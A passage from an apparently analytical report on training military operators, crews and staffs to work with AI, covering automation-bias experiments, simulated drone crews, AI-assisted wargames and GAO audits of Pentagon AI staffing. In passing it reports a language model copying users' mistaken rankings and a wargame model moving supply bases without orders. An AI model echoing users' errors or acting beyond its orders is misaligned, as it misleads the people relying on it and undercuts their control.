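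These are impressive results for an hour's work, and the game had the advantage of giving personal feedback. But every participant played a game or watched a video, so there was no untrained group to show how much people would improve just by retaking the test. The tests also covered biases the participants had just studied.

A later field study avoided both problems. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave one of the games to graduate business students, who also solved a case in class that nobody connected with the game. In the case, which resembled the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, students had to decide whether to enter a car race although the engine might fail in cold weather. The danger was clear only to those who compared two charts. Some students happened to play the game before the case and others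 after it.

Of the 108 students who had not yet played, 72.2% made the worse choice and raced, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had played. That is a relative fall of 19%, smaller than the 29% in the paper's abstract, and most of the trained students still made the mistake. Students picked their own training dates, so the groups may have differed, but the gap was wider (48.0% against 72.7%) among those who played within three days of the case.

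Sellier and colleagues found no significant fading of the effect. Among the 57 students who had played 43 to 52 days earlier, 63.2% raced, compared with 56.8% of those who had played more recently. But with so few students in the earlier group, the difference between their 63.2% and the untrained students' 72.2% could also be due to chance. The study is good evidence that the training transfers to a new kind of problem, but weaker evidence that the effect lasts seven weeks.

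None of this training involved advice from an AI. It might still help people judge such advice, since an AI's answer can act as an anchor, and a tool that finds support for an analyst's favourite theory reinforces confirmation bias. But people who have learned to look for contrary evidence may still not check an AI's work, and no trial here tested whether they do.

### Answering first, or changing the display

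Another routine requires people to write down their own answer before they see the AI's. This makes them look at the evidence, and any disagreement marks a case that deserves a second look. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a term that also covers other ways of interrupting automatic acceptance, such as withholding information.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reports that in earlier research, forcing functions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people made single, separate decisions. But in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing functions failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

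Answering first is also not enough by itself. Holbrook's participants all gave an answer before they heard the robot's, and still reversed it in more than half of the disagreements. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students attended a lecture on the limits of AI, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after they used a chatbot. The ranking improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so feeling influenced by the AI did not indicate that it had helped. The students improved overall, but the study had no group without the lecture or the first ranking, so it can't show what either contributed.

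People who write down their own answer before consulting a language model should do so where the model can't read it. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied people who solved ranking problems in conversation with a model. When a person's initial ranking was poor, the model's advice was worse too, because it picked up the person's mistakes instead of correcting them. A lesson in AI literacy and prompting reduced this copying but did not end it. An analyst who types "I think the convoy is carrying ammunition, do you agree?" has committed to an answer but may have lost the independent opinion they wanted.

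The alternative is to change what the display shows. *AI Watchdog* reports that in five earlier experiments with 731 people, showing explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors in which a more direct cue did better. The doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 for six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a rating from three other language models.

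Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14 points that doctors lost to planted errors in the earlier Pakistani trial, though this study used a newer model and different doctors. The traffic light should work best when the other models can spot the mistake. If they all rely on the same outdated target record, the light will be green for a wrong answer.

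A display can give the cue every time, even when the operator is tired, while a personal routine depends on the operator remembering it and having the time. But operators lose the cue when they move to a system without it. For air-defence crews, who often see the system's label first, the display matters more. An analyst with a day to write an assessment can use both.

### Does training just make people suspicious?

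Any method that emphasises errors could turn automation bias into algorithm aversion. In the worked session, a course that turned the first trainee into the general sceptic would cut the wrong advice they accept from four cases to two, but they would also reject eight more pieces of right advice. That change would reduce overall harm only if acting on wrong advice does more than four times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

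Experiments in which the advice is wrong unusually often can hide this drawback of scepticism. If half of the advice were wrong, the first trainee and the sceptic would both be right about 69% of the time. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the first trainee would be right 80% of the time and the sceptic 65%. In the trial of traffic-light cues, half of the recommendations contained errors, so some of the benefit may have come from doctors trusting the model less in general. The trial's overall scores can't rule that out.

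The limited evidence on whether training has this side effect is mildly reassuring. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI more broadly. The French pupils rejected incomplete prompts more often but were not reliably more likely to reject good ones. In Reichenbach's experiment, an early failure sharply reduced students' trust, but they responded by checking the advice, and the task let them check all of it. Her team did not measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses. Operators who have no independent evidence to check can only respond to lower trust by rejecting more advice, whether it is right or wrong.

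Trainers can discourage both following wrong advice and rejecting right advice by scoring both errors and including plenty of cases in which the AI is right and the trainee is wrong. Some trainees will need to learn to defer to the AI more often. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, though Kahn and colleagues can't say whether their training was the reason. The cadets also rejected some right advice.

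### New tasks and new models

People often don't transfer skills beyond the setting where they learned them. Bahner's students did not apply what they had learned about missed alarms to wrong diagnoses. But in Stringham's study, people sometimes seem to have applied descriptions of the model's weaknesses to questions the descriptions did not fit. They became much better at predicting the model's failures on general factual questions, from 13% to 87%, but much worse on moral scenarios, from 64% to 12%, and on machine-learning questions, from 50% to 8%.

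General habits have transferred more widely. The French pupils had practised on other subjects before they tackled the science problems, and Sellier's students applied lessons from a detective game to a decision about motor racing. This suggests teaching a general checking routine and adding specific warnings for each system and task, with examples of where each warning does not apply.

The specific warnings will also go out of date. Stringham and colleagues grouped school mathematics problems by the skill they required and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. At least four of the warnings someone had memorised for the older model would have been obsolete for the newer one. The newer model's errors were also more scattered, so a short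 list of warnings would have covered a smaller share of them. As models improve, lists of known failures may become less useful even when they are up to date.

A warning about an AI's weakness can do as much harm after an update as it did good before. Suppose an operator is right 65% of the time alone and learns to ignore an AI on a type of case where it is right only 40% of the time. Ignoring the AI gives the operator 25 more right answers per 100 cases than following it would. If an update raises the AI's accuracy on those cases to 90%, ignoring it gives 25 fewer. The operator won't notice unless somebody tells them how the cases turned out. An update could also make the AI worse at something the operator has learned to trust it with.

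An organisation can catch large changes between versions by keeping a small set of old cases with known answers and running each new version through them. Twenty cases of the type above would be enough, since the old version would get about eight right and the new one about 18. Small changes take many more cases to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 97% to 94%, the testers would need about 750 separate cases for each version. After finding a change, the trainers could rewrite the warnings and give operators a short session on it that includes a few of the new failures.

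## How are crews and staffs trained to work with AI together?

An operator who has learned to doubt an AI's answer still has to get the rest of the crew to act on that doubt. Unlike an operator working alone, a crew needs to settle who checks the AI's output, who may override it, how a junior member raises a concern, and who takes over if the AI fails mid-task.

Adding people to check the AI does not always help. Suppose one officer working alone catches half of an AI's mistakes. Two officers who check separately and just as carefully would catch 75% between them. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and so catches only a quarter, together they would catch about 44%, fewer than one officer working alone. A staff can reduce this risk by giving each officer something different to check, such as fuel for the logistics officer and missile ranges for the intelligence officer.

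In 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. Investigators concluded that the other crew members either had not grasped how serious the fuel shortage was or had not made their concern clear. US airlines then adopted crew resource management, which teaches crews to speak up, share out work and listen to one another. An AI's recommendation can discourage people from voicing doubts, as a confident captain can, because anyone who disagrees has to challenge both the recommendation and the colleagues who have already accepted it.

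The National Academies committee's 2022 report has a chapter on training people and AI as a team. It describes team training as well established for people, reviews the methods that work for them and discusses which could carry over to teams that include AI. It ends with a list of research needs, not a tested curriculum. *TG of the Month*, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), adds that the right training depends partly on whether an organisation regards the AI as a teammate or a tool.

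### A crew with software in the pilot's seat

The longest-running experiments use a simulated drone crew of three that photographs ground targets. The navigator sends the pilot the route and its speed and altitude limits. The pilot and photographer then agree on altitude, airspeed and camera settings, and the photographer tells the others whether the picture was good. All three communicate by text.

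Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, tested a software pilot built by the Air Force Research Laboratory, in work funded by the Office of Naval Research. They ran 30 crews through five 40-minute missions each. The pilot was the software in ten crews, a novice in another ten, and in the last ten a researcher who played an experienced pilot and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. The other crew members were students. Each score in the table starts at 1,000 and falls with errors or delays.

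| Pilot | Crew's mission score | Pilot's own score | Speed and success on each target | Average number of status updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 293 | 608 | 820 | 14.9 |
| Novice | 249 | 764 | 866 | 19.3 |
| Researcher as experienced pilot | 398 | 854 | 939 | 25.5 |

Crews with the software did about as well overall as novice crews (the 44-point gap was not statistically significant), but they handled each target less efficiently. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) reported the same pattern in the journal article *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*. Crews with the software volunteered less information and had to repeat more requests. Their scores also fell between the first and last missions, while crews with the experienced pilot improved.

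Before the software worked with people, it scored 889 in 120 test runs with simple programs as its partners, well above the human pilots' average of about 765. With human partners, who write unclear messages, leave things out and change their minds, it scored 608.

The size of the shortfall was measured on one early system. The software stopped responding in four missions, so Cooke and colleagues estimated the missing scores statistically. People also had to write to it using a fixed template, which current language models would not need. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a recent review, reports that crews with autonomous members still find it hard to reorganise when something unexpected happens.

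The crews with the experienced pilot are the most relevant to training. Their navigators and photographers were as new to the job as those in other crews, yet they shared more information and dealt better with surprises, such as a new target mid-mission. Some of the gain came from the pilot's own better flying. The rest suggests that one member with good habits, possibly a software one, can improve a whole crew.

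### Teaching a crew to handle failures

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2021), Johnson, Demir and colleagues tested that idea with 30 new crews in the same simulator. Participants believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher in another room following a script, so the researchers could make the "software" fail at planned moments.

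Every crew had half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission. Ten crews received only basic instruction. Another ten received coordination training. Their slides explained what information each teammate could see, and during the practice mission the AI pilot sent or asked for essential information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The last ten received calibration training, intended to give them realistic expectations. Their slides warned that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. During their practice mission, the pilot replied late to a message, so a researcher told the crew to resend it.

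The crews then flew five missions, with two failures in each of the last four. Some failures affected equipment, such as a cut message link between photographer and pilot, and others affected the pilot itself. In the hardest one, a simulated cyberattack sent the drone towards an enemy location while the pilot reported that everything was fine. The crew had to notice the contradiction and alert an intelligence cell.

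Crews with coordination training overcame more of the pilot's failures than crews with basic instruction. They also volunteered more information and processed targets more efficiently. Calibration training did not help crews overcome failures. At the end, crews with calibration training reported more trust in the pilot than the other crews did on a single question, but a longer questionnaire showed no difference.

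These results need replication because they did not match what Johnson and colleagues predicted. The researchers expected coordination training to help with equipment failures, where it made no difference, and calibration training to help with the pilot's failures. The analysis also counted only three failures by the pilot per crew, which left 30 attempts for each kind of training. Finally, the coordination training changed both the slides and the pilot's behaviour, so it is unclear which one helped.

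The design may also have understated the value of calibrated expectations. Only the pilot could steer the drone, so a crew that distrusted the pilot could keep trying or give up, but could not take over. A staff that can reject an AI's plan and write its own benefits more from knowing when the AI is unreliable.

### Learning each other's jobs, and drills that break the routine

The coordination slides were a mild form of cross-training, in which members of a team learn one another's roles. In a full version, members have a colleague's job explained to them, watch the colleague do it, and then do it themselves in a practice run. To cross-train with an AI, an officer could take the AI's place for one exercise, with only the data the AI receives. An officer who has to assess a target from an undated database entry will quickly see what information the software lacks. The drone simulator allows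 this kind of swap, because either a person or software can fill any of its three seats.

Designers or instructors can also tell the AI who is on the staff, what each person needs and when they need it, so that, for example, it warns the logistics officer about fuel without being asked.

Perturbation training deliberately disrupts a team's usual way of coordinating. The crew first practises until it has a routine. The instructor then breaks one link, for example by stopping messages between photographer and pilot, and the crew has to find another way to send them, such as through the navigator. In the next run the instructor disrupts something else, so the crew can't rely on a memorised solution.

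Johnson and colleagues report that earlier research found such drills effective at preparing all-human teams for unfamiliar conditions. They suspect that their own coordination training did not help crews handle equipment failures because it rehearsed one narrow sequence and gave them no practice at improvising. They recommend that future research combine it with cross-training and disruption drills, neither of which they tested. Both methods are therefore reasonable to borrow from human teams, but there is little direct evidence that they work for teams that include AI.

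A staff that plans with a language model could practise similar drills. An instructor could switch the model off halfway through a plan, give it an old list of available units, or let two sections receive contradictory answers. When the model is switched off, the staff has to reconstruct what the model had already produced, so the drill also tests whether anyone kept a record.

### Reviewing the AI's decisions after an exercise

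Army units normally end an exercise with an after-action review, in which the participants discuss what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to do differently. When an AI has taken part, the review has to cover its decisions too. The staff needs a record of what it asked, what data the system had, what answer it got and who accepted that answer. It can then work out whether a bad result came from the data, the wording of the question, the model or the person who approved it. Each cause needs a different remedy, and someone has to be responsible for carrying it out. The participants should also discuss whether anyone had a doubt and kept quiet.

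*Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and two students, describes a wargame at the US Army Command and General Staff College, which educates mid-career officers. The staff used a language model to judge the outcome of each move. For the first plan, they gave the model a detailed list of friendly actions, and it kept favouring the friendly side. For the second, they ran two copies of the model, one with the detailed list and one with only the main effort and key tasks. The staff found the second copy's results far more realistic, and by comparing the two they traced a fault to the way they had written their instructions.

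They handled another doubt less well. The model estimated that a friendly battalion of three companies, ordered to pin down more than five enemy companies, would keep 75% of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40%. The officers thought this too optimistic. According to the model's reply, its estimate included the full effect of air and artillery support, and the officers realised that they had assumed the support would achieve little. They reran the move with weaker support, and the battalion's estimated remaining combat power fell to between 55% and 70%.

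The article says this proved the model's logic sound. It did usefully expose an assumption the officers had not noticed, but the reruns show only that the model responds consistently to its inputs. A model that greatly overrated air support would have produced the same pattern, and the staff had already seen this one favour the friendly side. An independent check, such as a hand calculation from the doctrinal tables or a conventional combat simulation, could have settled the question.

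A review also benefits from an outsider, because sometimes neither the staff nor the AI raises the important point. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a US Army exercise in July 2025 in which strategists planned a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor their AI system brought up Taiwan, and the lead facilitator noticed the gap. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason their way to something unprecedented, but one omission is too little evidence for that, particularly since the students missed Taiwan too.

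### Training people and system together

In co-learning, an operator and an AI system repeatedly adjust to each other. The operator sees the system's judgement and the reasons for it, corrects it, and learns where the system tends to go wrong, while the system updates itself from the corrections. To find out whether this works, researchers have to test the person alone, the system alone and the two together, since any of the three could improve while another gets worse.

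The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fight's On!* (2025) describes a programme for training people to work with AI. Its test platform, Oko, simulates satellite monitoring. People and machine-learning models judge whether a spacecraft is manoeuvring or holding its position, and the platform records what both do. The laboratory ran a first test with Ohio State University in March 2025, and a second in February 2026 to see how the models adapted to people's input in real time. It used Joint Activity Testing, which varies the stress and uncertainty a team faces. The laboratory's account gives no results from either test. The laboratory still aims to build a tutor that would monitor what both people and AI know and recommend training to fill the gaps.

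Maathuis and Cools, whose simulated planning cell also relies on co-learning, cite an urban search and rescue experiment in which structured co-learning improved people's understanding of their robot partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. In their own simulation, learning and trust rose for the first half hour, but when conditions became volatile, trust collapsed faster than oversight could reduce the AI's authority in an orderly way. This warning is built into the simulation's assumptions.

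Co-learning creates two problems that a fixed system does not. If the software adapts to one crew, a replacement officer has to learn a system that behaves differently from the one they trained on. The software may also adopt the crew's mistakes, as language models do when a user's first answer is poor. An armed force could limit both problems by approving updates centrally and testing each one on old cases before crews receive it.

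### What have the staff colleges measured?

The best-known recent trial took place at the Command and General Staff College on 12 November 2025. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), written by the instructors and students involved, reports that 32 officers in two staff groups wargamed an Indo-Pacific campaign. The officers had two hours of instruction on writing prompts and overriding the AI. Each section entered its moves in a standard table, and an operator submitted them to the model, which returned a ruling of 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions, fuel and intelligence. The officers then met for 60 to 90 seconds to question or correct the ruling.

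The officers overrode the model repeatedly. They raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated missile salvos, and stopped it from moving supply bases without orders. When the conversation exceeded the model's memory, they restored the context with a prepared summary. Many staffs using such tools may lack a procedure like this for failures mid-task. The brief meetings are less reassuring. Reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes, so the officers must have read the rulings beforehand or divided them up. If they divided them, they could easily have missed a contradiction between the fuel and missile sections.

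The two groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams without AI completed one or two. The article calls this a fivefold gain, but nine is the total for both groups. If they played separately, each completed four or five turns, a little over twice as many as the fastest team without AI. The article also counts the nine turns as 900 because the model ran many random variations of each one. These variations show how much a move's outcome can vary, but they don't test other plans.

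The gain in speed is probably real, but the claims about quality are harder to assess. The AI-assisted officers reportedly identified 40% more risks and possible developments, but the article gives no counting method or estimate of how many were genuine. The model did flag a fuel shortage at a staging base that the logistics planners had missed. Senior observers thought the final plans were comparable to those of an experienced headquarters, but they knew about the AI, and several of the students who built the tool were in the two groups.

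Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, says that an exercise in which some teams used AI gave officers a deeper understanding of doctrine, and quotes students who found it valuable. But nobody tested whether the officers learned more. A short planning problem without AI, given a week later to both the AI-assisted teams and the others, would have tested the claim. Delaporte (2026), in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, nevertheless cites the trial as showing that AI-assisted wargaming strengthens planners' grasp of doctrine.

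The US Army War College, which educates more senior officers, has published a less flattering case. In a game on 18 July 2025, organisers at first discouraged a team from using AI because of problems in earlier games. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran on GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan ignored resource limits. The players noticed about half an hour into the game, but one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the delay nearly made the team lose.

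They describe their evidence as anecdotal, and they had no measure of how often teams without AI stick to a bad first plan. But the incident shows that a group can find an error and still be slow to correct it. Someone on that team needed the authority to discard the plan, and the others needed to know who had it.

| Trial | Learning | Tool's performance | Opinions and observations |
|---|---|---|---|
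| Army War College game, July 2025 | Not tested | Players found a flaw in one plan | Researchers' observations |
| Command and General Staff College, November 2025 | Not tested | Speed compared with other teams; accuracy not measured | Students, instructors and senior observers |
| Command and General Staff College, two-plan wargame | Not tested | Two styles of instruction compared; staff judged realism | Staff's own judgement |

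The Army War College has also revived *Kriegsspiel*, a 19th-century Prussian wargame in which an umpire judges the moves, with AI helping to write responses to the players. According to War Room, the college's online journal, the results were "universally positive" and the participating faculty considered their own exercise a success.

### Do exercises build trust, and is it deserved?

Supporters often say that these exercises build trust in AI. At the Command and General Staff College, an international officer was at first sceptical of the model's use of probabilities, but by the fourth turn his group was using its output to refine its plans for coalition fires. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that STRIKE, its planned course for operators of AI systems, will "improve operator trust in systems they did not build and cannot fully control".

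Trust can rise in an exercise because the system happened to work that day. If a model's ruling is seriously wrong in one turn out of ten, a staff that plays nine turns has about a 39% chance of seeing no serious error. A staff that sees none would understandably leave with too much confidence. Even a staff that sees an error may not recognise it, because wargames rarely provide a right answer to check against.

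*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) found that trust was related to team performance in drone crews, but crews may trust a pilot more because their missions are going well. When Johnson's team varied the training, the crews that ended with the most trust handled the pilot's failures no better than untrained crews did, and the crews that handled those failures best trusted the pilot less.

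Planted errors, which helped individual trainees, therefore belong in group exercises too. Wilcox and Metcalf likewise recommend that planners "break models in training" before relying on them in operations. Organisers could also ask participants before and after the exercise how often the system is right, and compare their answers with its record. If the system is right 80% of the time, an exercise that lowers a staff's estimate from 95% to 82% has worked even though trust has fallen, and one that raises it from 50% to 78% has worked just as well.

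Armed forces can collect this kind of evidence outside a laboratory. Brewer, Baker and colleagues recorded gunnery scores and measures of team trust when US Army crews used armed robotic vehicles in live-fire exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020 (*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*). Staff colleges can collect it more easily because instructors can plant the errors and record how many the staff catches, who catches them, and whether the others listen.

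## What skills gaps do institutions report?

Governments usually identify skills gaps by counting jobs or asking officials what they lack. They rarely measure skills by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch. Their reports also often mix four groups of people who need different skills.

| Group | What they need to be able to do | Public evidence of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists who build AI | Design, train and modify models | The Pentagon has not worked out how many it has |
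| Staff who buy and test AI | Compare vendors, write contract terms, measure performance | Interviews with officials, and unfilled oversight posts |
| Commanders | Decide when to use a system and when not to | Almost none |
| Ordinary users | Accept good output and reject bad output | Experiments, but no official measurement |

Closing one skills gap can leave others open. Hiring more machine-learning engineers would not help analysts spot false summaries, and training analysts to check summaries would not help contracting officers judge whether a vendor's test results are meaningful.

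### Who belongs to the AI workforce?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its fullest audit of military AI staffing, *Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2023. GAO found that the Defense Department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce. Defining the workforce means describing it precisely enough to settle who is in it, and identifying it means attaching codes to jobs in personnel databases so that someone can count them.

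The department had approved five AI work roles: a machine-learning specialist, a test and evaluation specialist, a risk and ethics specialist, an adoption specialist and an "innovation leader". But it had not loaded the codes for these roles into its databases or decided what qualifies a person for each one, and nobody had a deadline for doing so.

Judging by their titles, none of the five roles covers ordinary users, so the count would exclude an analyst who reads AI summaries all day or an officer who approves targets ranked by software. The department also has a much broader scheme from 2020, which sorts its entire workforce into six groups by the AI training they need. Officials also use the terms "digital workforce" and "innovation workforce", which both include AI but have no standard definition. Depending on the term used, the AI workforce could range from a few specialists to everyone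 in the department.

In 2021, 11 of 16 defence organisations told the Pentagon's AI centre that the lack of a definition was one reason they had not begun to plan their AI staffing.

Job titles are a poor substitute for a definition of AI work. The centre also surveyed civilians who said they did AI work, and more than a quarter of the 93 who answered were operations researchers, who apply mathematics to military problems. Six other occupations, including computer science and meteorology, had roughly five to nine people each. Counting only computer scientists would have missed about nine in ten of the group. The survey reached only people who had already identified themselves as doing AI work, so it does not measure how many others there are.

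### The department's objections and the three recommendations

The department only partly agreed with GAO. It argued that the auditors had confused occupational series, which are civil-service job categories such as data science, with work roles, which describe the tasks someone does. For example, someone classified as a meteorologist can have the work role of an AI specialist. The distinction is real, but GAO replied that it had followed the government's own guidance and that the department never explained where it had confused the two. GAO did remove some specific examples from its recommendations, which gave the department more freedom to choose its own steps.

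Pentagon officials also wanted to wait for the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal job categories. A 2020 law required the office to create or update a category for AI work by June 2022. The office decided that no single category would suit every agency and promised guidance instead. GAO saw no reason to wait, because the department expected one of its own remaining steps to take until January 2025. The office has since lost 35% of its staff, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Warns OPM Workforce Cuts Could Worsen Longstanding Skills Gaps*, and is less able to help agencies define new kinds of jobs.

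The status of the recommendations below comes from GAO's own tracking, which recorded no news from the department between August 2024 and September 2025.

| GAO's recommendation | The department's plan of August 2024 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility for defining and identifying the AI workforce | Name AI officers and managers across the department by March 2027 | Open |
| Set a timeline | Code the AI work roles by September 2026, with extra funding needed | Open |
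| Make the personnel plan consistent with the department's strategies | New plan, with pilot schemes for recruiting AI staff | Partly addressed, but the terms still vary |

The first two were still open in May 2026. In October, after the target date for coding had passed, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to name an owner and set a timeline, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

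GAO audited procedures and did not test people's skills. The department could carry out all three recommendations and know exactly how many AI specialists it had without learning how good they were. GAO also did not estimate how many more it needs. The best-known claim of a severe shortage comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up. In 2021 the commission called the department's "talent deficit" one of the greatest obstacles to being ready for AI by 2025, but this was an expert judgement because there was no agreed count.

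### Who can buy and test AI?

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) is the best source on skills gaps among staff who buy AI. The auditors interviewed officials at five federal agencies, including the Defense Department, and examined 13 purchases, four of them military. Officials at all five agencies said that limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers made buying AI harder. One team at the Department of Veterans Affairs had trouble writing the criteria for choosing between vendors.

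The agreement among all five agencies is weaker evidence than it seems, because GAO picked out the problems that most of them had raised and then checked that all five shared them. Officials also have little reason to deny that more experts would help.

Specific failures are better evidence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a tool for assessing disaster damage without obtaining certain data rights, and then could not share the tool's results with other federal and state agencies. Staff on the Maven programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff about rights to data and software, but still wanted more training on the contract clauses.

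The Pentagon is also short of people to oversee its AI. GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* covers Responsible AI, the department's term for its approach to making systems safe and trustworthy. The division in charge was authorized to have ten staff but had filled three posts by February 2026. Its officials did not expect to fill the rest during a restructuring, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

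The department reported 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each of the three staff. Their actual workload is lighter because the armed services do much of the oversight themselves. The staffing count is one of the firmer numbers in these reports because ten posts are easy to count, but it does not show what the seven missing people would have caught.

GAO also surveyed officials at ten military services and agencies about one AI project each. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials said better access to people who knew the Pentagon's guidelines would help them. GAO cautions that the survey does not represent the whole Defense Department. Even if the ten projects had been a random sample, the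 true share of officials who did not know could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Some of the problems in the survey have little to do with skills. An Air Force respondent complained that vendors reveal too little about their models' data and algorithms, and a Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available in classified settings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the report.

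### Commanders and ordinary users

Pentagon strategy documents leave decisions to military leaders and authorised personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Yet none of the audits measures whether those leaders know when to rely on AI.

Figures from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, suggest a gap between what officers learn and what they do in practice. The Army's school at Fort Sill teaches that a corps-level cell can deal with 13 or 14 targets a day, he told a 2026 conference covered by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. In the Iran campaign, he said, US forces dealt with more than 1,000 a day, or 13,000 in 38 days, though that total averages about 342 a day. The total also covers a whole campaign, while the school's figure covers one cell, so the comparison cannot show how much more a single cell can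 now do. Stanley presented the increase as a success, but his figures do not show whether commanders judged those targets as skillfully as they would have judged 14.

Ordinary users are the largest group, but the official reports cover them least. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described himself as one in Fortune (2026), saying he could load his papers into an AI tool and have it draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Someone still has to judge whether the draft is right, and that person holds none of the five AI work roles.

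Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that the shortage of oversight staff could make it harder to teach troops about the limits of AI systems. His view is reasonable, but experiments such as Bono's trial with security analysts are stronger evidence of a skills gap among users.

### What did the 2025 cuts remove?

While institutions were reporting shortages, the Defense Department cut more than 78,000 civilian staff in 2025, about 10% of the total, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). It approved about 53,200 applications to resign on favourable terms and hired about 59,500 fewer people than in recent years.

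Federal law requires the department to analyse how planned cuts would affect seven things, including workload, readiness and lethality. GAO found that the department had not done this consistently. Navy officials believed they had such an analysis on file but could not produce it. Of 12 parts of the department whose officials described the results, eight reported measurable benefits and nine reported difficulties. GAO reported that the losses included institutional knowledge. Congress has since required an analysis for any cut of 50 or more civilians outside the normal budget process.

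GAO did not examine AI skills in this audit, and the department would have struggled to do so itself. It had not finished assigning codes to its AI jobs, so it could not reliably count how many of the people who left had done AI work. They may have left at the average rate of one in ten, or at a higher rate, since many departures were voluntary and people with good offers from technology companies had more reason than most to leave.

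The Trump administration is openly hostile to GAO. Noury (2026) reports in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* that the White House budget director, Russ Vought, said the office "shouldn't exist". This hostility is a reason to check GAO's audit for bias, but the staffing figures come from the Pentagon's own data. The Pentagon also agreed with GAO's one recommendation, to collect and share lessons from the cuts, but GAO still lists it as open.

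### Why 24,000 vacancies don't measure ability

*Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports a November 2026 conference speech by Mark Gorak, who helps run the Pentagon's cyber workforce programme. He said the workforce was 24,000 people short "out of about 240,000 total". The shortfall is 10% if 240,000 is the number of posts, or about 9% if it is the number of people now employed. Gorak gave no breakdown by job, so it is unclear whether the department lacks network engineers, intrusion analysts or people who can build AI.

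The cyber shortage may also overlap with the AI shortage. The five AI roles have been part of the department's cyber workforce framework since 2022, so adding a separate estimate of missing AI specialists to the 24,000 could count some posts twice.

Vacancies also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to skill. A hiring freeze creates them even when good candidates are plentiful, and they can fall while people are leaving if posts are cut too. In 2025 some parts of the department had to abolish a post for every employee who applied to resign under one programme, whether or not managers approved the application. Suppose an office has 100 posts and 90 staff. If nine people apply to leave and managers approve three, the office is left with 91 posts and 87 staff, and its vacancies fall from ten to four.

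The more basic problem is that vacancy counts don't measure how well existing staff can work with AI. Suppose there are 216,000 cyber staff and, for illustration, that 30% of them can reliably spot a wrong AI verdict (no one has published the real figure). Filling all 24,000 vacancies with equally skilled people would add 7,200 who can do this. Raising the share among existing staff to 50% would add 43,200 without filling any vacancies.

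A test of only 400 randomly chosen staff would estimate the share to within about five percentage points if it used realistic cases and included wrong advice.

Gorak described a plan to test job candidates on a cyber range, a simulated network for practice, by giving them tasks the job requires under a strict time limit. They could use AI, and he implied that they would not finish in time without it. This would be far more informative than a CV. But a time limit rewards people who accept the AI's answers quickly, so the test would need planted errors to show whether candidates can also reject wrong answers.

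Gorak was speaking partly as a recruiter, and reporting a large shortage helps make the case for more staff and money. The order of magnitude is still believable, because personnel offices can count unfilled posts even when they can't measure skill.

### Does Britain know more about its gaps?

The UK House of Commons Defence Committee made the same complaint as GAO. Its January 2025 report, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, urged the Ministry of Defence to identify its gaps in infrastructure, data management and AI skills. According to Computer Weekly, the committee saw a mismatch between "rhetoric and reality" on British military AI.

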